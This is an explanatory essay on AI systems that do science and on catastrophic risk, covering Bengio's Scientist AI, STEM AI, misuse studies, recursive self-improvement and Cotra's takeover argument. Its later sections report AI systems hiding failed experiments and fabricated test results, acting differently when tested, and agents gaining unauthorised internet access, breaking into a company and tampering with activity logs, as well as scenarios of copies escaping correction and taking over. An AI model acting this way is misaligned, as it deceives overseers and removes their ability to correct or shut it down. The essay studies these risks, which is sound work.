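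Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build an oracle without such a goal. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the work between two parts:

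1. A world model generates theories that explain the observations in terms of causes and effects. A theory gets more weight if it is simple and if it makes the observations likely.
2. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It averages over the theories according to their weights. An exact average would take far too long, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates.

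Training only brings the two parts' probabilities closer to the ones that the evidence and starting assumptions support, and neither part receives a reward for changing the world.

Suppose a laboratory asks a system whether heating a new powder will release a toxic gas. The system gives a weight of 70% to a theory on which the risk is 1%, and 30% to another on which it is 40%. The average risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%. If the laboratory accepts risks of up to 5%, it would heat the powder after a report of 1% but not after a report of 13%.

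The same probabilities can guide research, because a short ordinary program could use them to calculate which experiment would be most informative.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop this idea. In July 2026 it released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims. Bengio and his colleagues think current language models can acquire goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by being rewarded for answers that people approve of. Their design changes both the data and the training.

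Before training, software would mark each statement in the data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as something that somebody claimed. If a novel contains the line "I must not let them switch me off", the predictor would learn that an author wrote the line and would have to explain why, rather than learn to continue the text as if the wish were its own. The possible explanations for a claim such as "this compound is safe" must include that the compound is safe, so the system can learn about the world from claims without taking them all as true. The paper lists what this software must do but does not provide the software.

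The training must also be "consequence-invariant". The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but developers may not reward it for those effects or choose between two versions of it based on what happened after people used them. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor honest in the technical sense that its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects they might have, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

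The paper illustrates the formal condition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction influenced by the published forecast. A predictor that treats up and down as mirror images cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, which doesn't move when up and down are swapped, so the condition does not rule out all steering. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

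When people use the system, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm over the whole period of use by more than a second threshold.

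Training involves chance, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. The paper groups them into bands according to their training error and makes four main assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training. Call the largest fraction in any band R.
- Training multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by no more than some number C.
- Nothing in the training rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.
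- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the system towards harm.

The main result is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because training raises the dangerous fraction of any band by at most a factor of C, to at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The ban on rewarding consequences is the reason to expect a small C, because training would have no signal that leads it towards dangerous predictors. The inequality holds even without the ban.

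The result is therefore only as strong as the argument that R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

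The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow harms, caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be as high as 1%. Hidden goals would also produce many errors with a common purpose. The paper acknowledges that the dangerous errors could lie in directions where many predictors err, which would invalidate its estimate of how rare those errors are.

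Nobody can currently compute R or C. R concerns predictors produced by random initialisation, and random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot simply sample good ones and count how many are dangerous. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Even a perfect predictor might not be safe behind the guardrail, because small risks can accumulate. A thousand answers that each multiplied the odds of a harm by 1.01 would together multiply those odds by about 21,000. The paper assumes that a perfect predictor would stay below the threshold for the whole period, and leaves developers to check this for a particular system.

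The definition of danger also depends on what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, not on what will actually happen. It therefore excludes hazards that nobody has evidence of yet, which is a serious gap for a system meant to help with discoveries. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument addresses hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

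### Doubts about the proposal

Critics doubt that such a system could keep up with agents. Branwen argues that agents learn more because they choose their own data. Bengio and colleagues answer that the whole system can gather information even if the predictor does not act. Separate code that people can inspect could search databases and run simulations, then pass the results to the predictor as evidence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his method changes only the training objective and how the data are processed.

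If that is right, developers could keep their existing types of network and most of their equipment. The paper claims that the new predictor would retain the abilities of a language model, but this is an engineering requirement that its authors have not tested. If the method needs far more computing to reach the same ability, developers will have a reason to prefer agents. One critic of the 2025 proposal added that the extra computing might make hidden goals more likely, which would cancel some of the benefit.

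A more basic worry is that a system may develop goals without being rewarded for having them. A system that predicts the world well will probably form hypotheses about itself, and part of the network might learn to plan ahead because planning helps it predict. Bengio replies in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

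The "ELK" in Bengio's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it represents internally. In LawZero's design, the system states its reasons as sentences and uses the probabilities of those sentences to reach its final answer. A false reason should then conflict with the system's other reports, and training penalises such conflicts. Bengio accepts that the system could still withhold something it knows. The check would also miss knowledge that the network cannot put into words.

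A system's predictions can also change the world even if the system has no goal. Suppose a funding agency asks whether research on solid electrolytes will produce a commercial battery within ten years. If the system answers 5%, the agency withdraws its money and the research fails. If it answers 60%, the agency funds the research, which may well succeed. Both answers could prove accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to give. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody heard its prediction. In their 2026 design, separate code can choose between self-fulfilling answers using rules that people have written and can audit.

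Finally, people can turn a predictor into an agent. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Similarly, a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what a capable agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer and report the result back. The critics conclude that the distinction between agents and other systems is less sharp than Bengio suggests.

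A defender of the proposal replied that the line between predictors and agents may be blurred, but systems can still differ greatly in how agentic they are. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price will almost certainly be a powerful agent. One trained only to give accurate probabilities has had no practice at causing outcomes, even if someone later acts on its answers. This is a good reason to expect less danger from the predictor, though not from whatever people build around it. According to the 2025 paper, technical measures alone cannot prevent deliberate misuse, and laws and treaties are also necessary.

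An artificial scientist in King's sense has to run experiments and decide what to do next, so it needs other components built around the predictor. LawZero's safety case covers the predictor but not those components. The organisation says it is now working on agents that use the predictor, and it also wants the predictor to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. To do this reliably, the predictor would have to predict the consequences of an agent's plan at least as well as the agent does.

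### A scientist that knows nothing about people

A developer could instead restrict what the system knows. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described this approach as "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train the system on mathematics, science and engineering but leave out information about people, so it might design a better battery without knowing that anyone would read the design.

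To deceive someone, a system needs some understanding of what that person believes and will notice. A system without this understanding could still make mistakes, but it would struggle to hide them deliberately or persuade its operators to give it more freedom. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant add that human checks would be more reliable if the system were ignorant of people. A reviewer's opinion remains independent evidence if the system cannot predict what will impress the reviewer. Otherwise, the system may produce work that impresses the reviewer whether or not it is right.

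Keeping information about people out of the data would be hard. Scientists argue with one another in their papers, and programmers write comments for their colleagues. Even a list of engineering problems would reveal something about whoever set them. From designs for chairs, door handles and hearing aids, a good reasoner could work out roughly how large people are, how they move and which sounds they can hear. Working out how to flatter someone would be harder, so this information might not matter much at first. But nobody knows how much a very capable system could infer from it.

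Some of this knowledge is also necessary. A medical system has to know human biology, and a good clinical trial plan allows for patients who forget their tablets. Engineers need to know that people drop phones, leave them in hot cars and buy cheap chargers, or they may design a battery that meets its written specification and still catches fire. A system without this knowledge needs a person to write every such condition into the specification, which makes specification gaming more likely.

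The restriction would also make the system less capable. Language models learn much of how to reason, explain and follow instructions from ordinary text, which is full of information about people. The systems that have done well in research so far, such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, are general models of this kind. STEM AI therefore looks most practical for narrow work with formal inputs, such as finding proofs or predicting the properties of crystals. Bengio and colleagues also consider narrow systems safer, and suggest that a Scientist AI could generate training data for them that leaves out skills such as persuasion and hacking.

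### What people can check

All these proposals leave some results for people to check, and the cost of checking varies enormously.

| Result | What a machine can check cheaply | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Laboratory finding | The calculations and the records | Whether another explanation fits, which may take a new experiment |
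| Large program or design | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover everything that matters |
| Hundreds of papers | Formatting, citations and whether the code runs | Whether the conclusions follow, and which papers deserve attention |

A computer can check the Riemann proof far faster than a person can read the much shorter Bun program. Much of this difference arises because people want to know whether the proof establishes a single statement, while the program has to do thousands of things correctly, and nobody has written all of them down.

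FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, writes papers much faster than one person could review them. It started on 12 February 2026 and produced more than 166 papers in machine learning and related fields in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three days per paper for reviewing their own agents' work. At that rate, one person would need about 500 working days to review what FARS wrote in less than three weeks.

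*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents software that helps people decide which of these papers to read. It displays the papers and their reviews, which another AI system wrote, as linked charts. One chart shows the scores, another shows which faults occur together, and others show how topics and faults change over time. A researcher might start with the scores, look for recurring faults, and then pick out unusual papers to read in full.

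Pal and Mueller tried it on the first 103 papers. About three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, which they class as acceptable. Lower-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with other methods, missed related work or lacked adequate statistical tests. Over time, complaints about missing detail became less common, but complaints about overly narrow testing became more common. A developer could use such trends, which someone reading one paper at a time could miss, to decide what to fix.

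The charts are a much less reliable guide to which papers are right. The software measures a paper's novelty by how rare its keywords are among the other papers in the collection, so unusual wording can make a paper look original. Its impact measure is the AI reviewer's score. If the reviewer misses the same kinds of errors as the system that wrote the paper, a false result can rank among the most promising. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and experts have not yet evaluated the software.

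Gusev and Bernal Neira propose having experts check a random sample, which avoids this problem but is a poor way to find one dangerous result. If one of 166 papers contained instructions that nobody should publish, someone who read 20 at random would have only a 12% chance of finding it. People therefore need to check random samples to measure overall quality and also search separately for particular hazards, and they have to know which ones to look for.

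When a group cannot check results fast enough, it can slow the system down or limit what it may do. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), Xiangru Tang, Qiao Jin and colleagues argue that safety should come first in scientific agents built from language models. They assess an agent's risk by its user's intent, its scientific field and what its actions could affect. A well-intended request can still cause harm if, for example, the agent plans a chemical reaction without noticing that it produces a dangerous by-product.

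Tang and colleagues propose safeguards for the people, the agent and its surroundings. Users would need training and perhaps a licence, and auditors would examine records of their requests. Developers would train agents to recognise hazards and refuse unsafe tasks. Agents would also learn from the effects of their actions, preferably in a simulation before they use real equipment. Licences and audits do little to stop a licensed user from trusting a wrong answer, and a simulation can miss the reaction that makes an experiment dangerous. Tang and colleagues do not oppose giving agents more autonomy, but they want developers to put the safeguards in place first.

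## What the ability would add to catastrophic risk

Safeguards such as those Tang and colleagues propose work best against known hazards. An artificial scientist could also discover hazards that nobody has prepared for, which is why automated science gets particular attention in arguments about catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic that kills millions or a permanent loss of human control over AI. AI research is also a kind of science, so a system that can do it could help build a more capable successor. Karnofsky's PASTA threshold reflects both possibilities.

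Speed makes both more dangerous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could advance faster than society can steer or adapt to it. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Even King, who wants to build artificial scientists, warns that they could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

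### A person gains expertise they lack

Misuse requires a series of steps, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them:

1. Someone wants to cause mass harm but lacks the expertise.
2. An AI system provides it, despite the developer's safeguards.
3. The person turns the information into something that works.
4. Nobody notices in time to stop them.
5. The harm spreads faster than others can contain it.

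A language model helps most directly with step 2. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that help carries over to step 3. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five biology tasks that have legitimate uses but could also contribute to harm. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters.

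Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The models often gave wrong details, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Practical skill mattered here, as it did for the laser builders Collins studied.

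The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps.

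Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are more than a year old, and software that automates laboratory work could change the outcome. A robotic laboratory could do much of the work that the novices failed to do. But its operator could refuse a suspicious request, so whether automation makes step 3 easier for an attacker depends partly on how well operators check requests.

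Developers set thresholds for such risks in advance. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released the model with additional biological safeguards. Anthropic's judgement is compatible with the trial, because a model can have dangerous knowledge that a novice cannot use.

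CB-1 is mainly about giving people expertise that already exists, whereas CB-2 is about creating something new, which requires hypotheses, experiments and judgement. An artificial scientist would therefore add most to the risk at CB-2. The poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agent would hinder harmful research too, but a skilled team could make up for it with their own.

### AI speeds up AI research

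The second route to catastrophe is a feedback loop in AI research, which need not involve anyone who wants to cause harm. AI systems do a growing share of the research, which produces better systems that speed up the research again. If the feedback loop is strong enough, AI improves faster than governments and companies can respond.

The cycle sustains itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. The table shows what happens after a first gain of one unit, with no extra staff or computers.

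| Further gain from each unit gained | First five gains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13 | Progress fades, after a total gain of 2.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Progress continues at the same pace |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 | Progress accelerates |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates where AI research falls in this range. It multiplies three quantities: how much a better model adds to research effort, how much that effort improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve the next model. The cycle sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

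They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They estimate from past data that the second quantity is about 1 and the third about 6.5. The first must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point improvement must make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives roughly 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). That is 0.6 of the required 15% (first row of the table). They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

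This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if it is, the feedback is weaker. But they put the return to research effort at 1, while Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Those values lower the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%, and the estimate of 9% could be enough to reach it.

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in the computers used for training as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people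 still directed the research.

The pace of progress can double even if the cycle does not sustain itself. In the first row of the table, feedback makes the total gain 2.5 times as large, but progress still fades without new resources. It is more worrying that employees with the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If their research really became twice as productive, and the newer model scored fewer than five points more, the return would exceed 15% a point. But people may overrate their own gains, and working faster does not give them more computers for experiments.

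Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could have shown other companies how to go faster.

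Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In September, the company reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. But on 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

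Several obstacles could still stop the cycle. Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns, shortages of computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs that last three months or more. They call the evidence on computing mixed. Cunningham and colleagues say AI may speed up only some parts of the work. For example, a program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become only twice as fast, however good the researcher is. Because of such limits, progress could speed up briefly and then stop.

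If no obstacle stops it, AI progress could accelerate very quickly after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the returns they cite, its pace could increase tenfold in about 18 months. At that pace, AI would advance by about 20 of today's years during the two years it might take to pass a law. A company or state could also turn a small lead into a decisive one, and the courts, rivals and officials that normally limit its power might be unable to keep up.

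The acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in mathematics, software and other fields where a computer can check the results. It could produce powerful hacking tools while biologists are still waiting for the results of experiments.

### A scientist trained to please people

The third route begins with a system whose goals conflict with people's. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described an influential version of this route in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific and engineering research on a computer. People rate its work on many kinds of task, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

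Cotra assumes that the company is racing its competitors, that this training method is enough to produce a capable scientist, and that the company takes only obvious safety measures. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To do research well, Alex learns to plan creatively over long periods.
2. It also learns how its training works and how the people who rate it think.
3. Those people make mistakes. If Alex can hide a failed experiment without anyone noticing, hiding it earns a better rating than admitting it. Training therefore rewards whatever looks good, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".
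4. When people catch Alex cheating and give it a low rating, it may learn to be honest or only to cheat where they won't notice.
5. The company runs many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. People gradually lose the ability to correct them.
6. Whether Alex seeks high ratings or something else, it can secure more of it by taking control than by leaving people able to retrain it or shut it down. So the copies take over.

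In the argument, Alex behaves well until step 5, so good behaviour during testing is not evidence against it. Researchers can still test some of the premises separately.

There is now evidence for steps 2 to 4. The Darwin Gödel Machine provided a small example of step 3 when it removed the markers that would have exposed its made-up test results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

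In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR investigated that August and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the tests were scored. This resembles the training game, but it is not evidence of a plan to take over.

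Step 5 has begun in some parts of AI research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, people would need nearly two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags, though a company could assign more staff in an emergency. People still set the overall direction of research and decide which models to release.

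Even those decisions may give people less control than they appear to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people the agents advised chose that option 86% of the time. The figure overstates the agents' influence if many people would have chosen the same option anyway.

Step 6 has the least support. Rewarding a system for high ratings may not make it want high ratings, just as a person who learned to be polite through praise may stay polite when nobody is there to praise them. Alex might learn to be honest because honesty usually worked, or care only about finishing the current task. Cotra considers such possibilities but sees no good reason to rely on them. Kirgis and colleagues' agent appeared honest, which fits the more hopeful view, but a system that behaves well only for now could appear honest too.

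Harm could also build up without a plan to take over. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a model with bad aims helps train and test its successor, which inherits those aims. Each generation is more capable than the last, so the same fault becomes more dangerous. The cycle breaks if people or independent tests catch the fault in any generation.

Assessments of current models are fairly reassuring. Anthropic judged in September that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in November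 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### Slow adoption and faster defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against expecting a sudden catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so institutions would have time to adapt.

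Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A hospital would not let an AI system prescribe drugs unsupervised just because it had scored well on a test. The system would first have to prove reliable in less risky work. Cotra would reply that Alex would pass this trial too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also rely on controls that work even if the system is untrustworthy, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on its access.

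The argument that slow adoption limits risk is weakest inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately. A person planning an attack doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI either. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit the damage a system could do, because fewer institutions would have given it control of anything important.

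Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to become more resilient, partly by using AI for defence. When a fraudster asks a model to write a marketing email, the request often looks legitimate, but a mail filter can still stop the message. An artificial scientist could likewise find software flaws before attackers do, or design vaccines.

Whether defence keeps up with attack depends on the field. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up both in computer security, where both are largely digital. In biology they see an imbalance, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient. It also matters whether the dangerous ability or the protection against it arrives first.

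| Disputed point | Would support the case for high risk | Would support the case for lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices | In a larger trial with current models or laboratory robots, many more novices succeed | Such a trial again finds little difference |
| Feedback in AI research | Progress keeps accelerating with no growth in staff or computing | Each new model adds less to research than the last |
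| Hidden aims | Models behave worse when they have strong evidence that nobody is watching | Auditors who don't know which models have planted faults reliably find them |
| Adoption | Companies let AI approve risky decisions before it has a long record of reliability | Years pass between a new ability and its use in critical work |
| Defence | The time needed for an attack falls faster than the time needed to respond | Software repairs and vaccines reach people sooner than new threats do |

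Waiting for some of this evidence would be too dangerous, since a successful attack would settle the question only after the harm was done. A company can test human oversight much earlier. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed AI proposals in with the real ones and publishing the share that human approvers reject. If approvers let most of the flawed proposals through, the company would know that they were signing off on proposals without really judging them.
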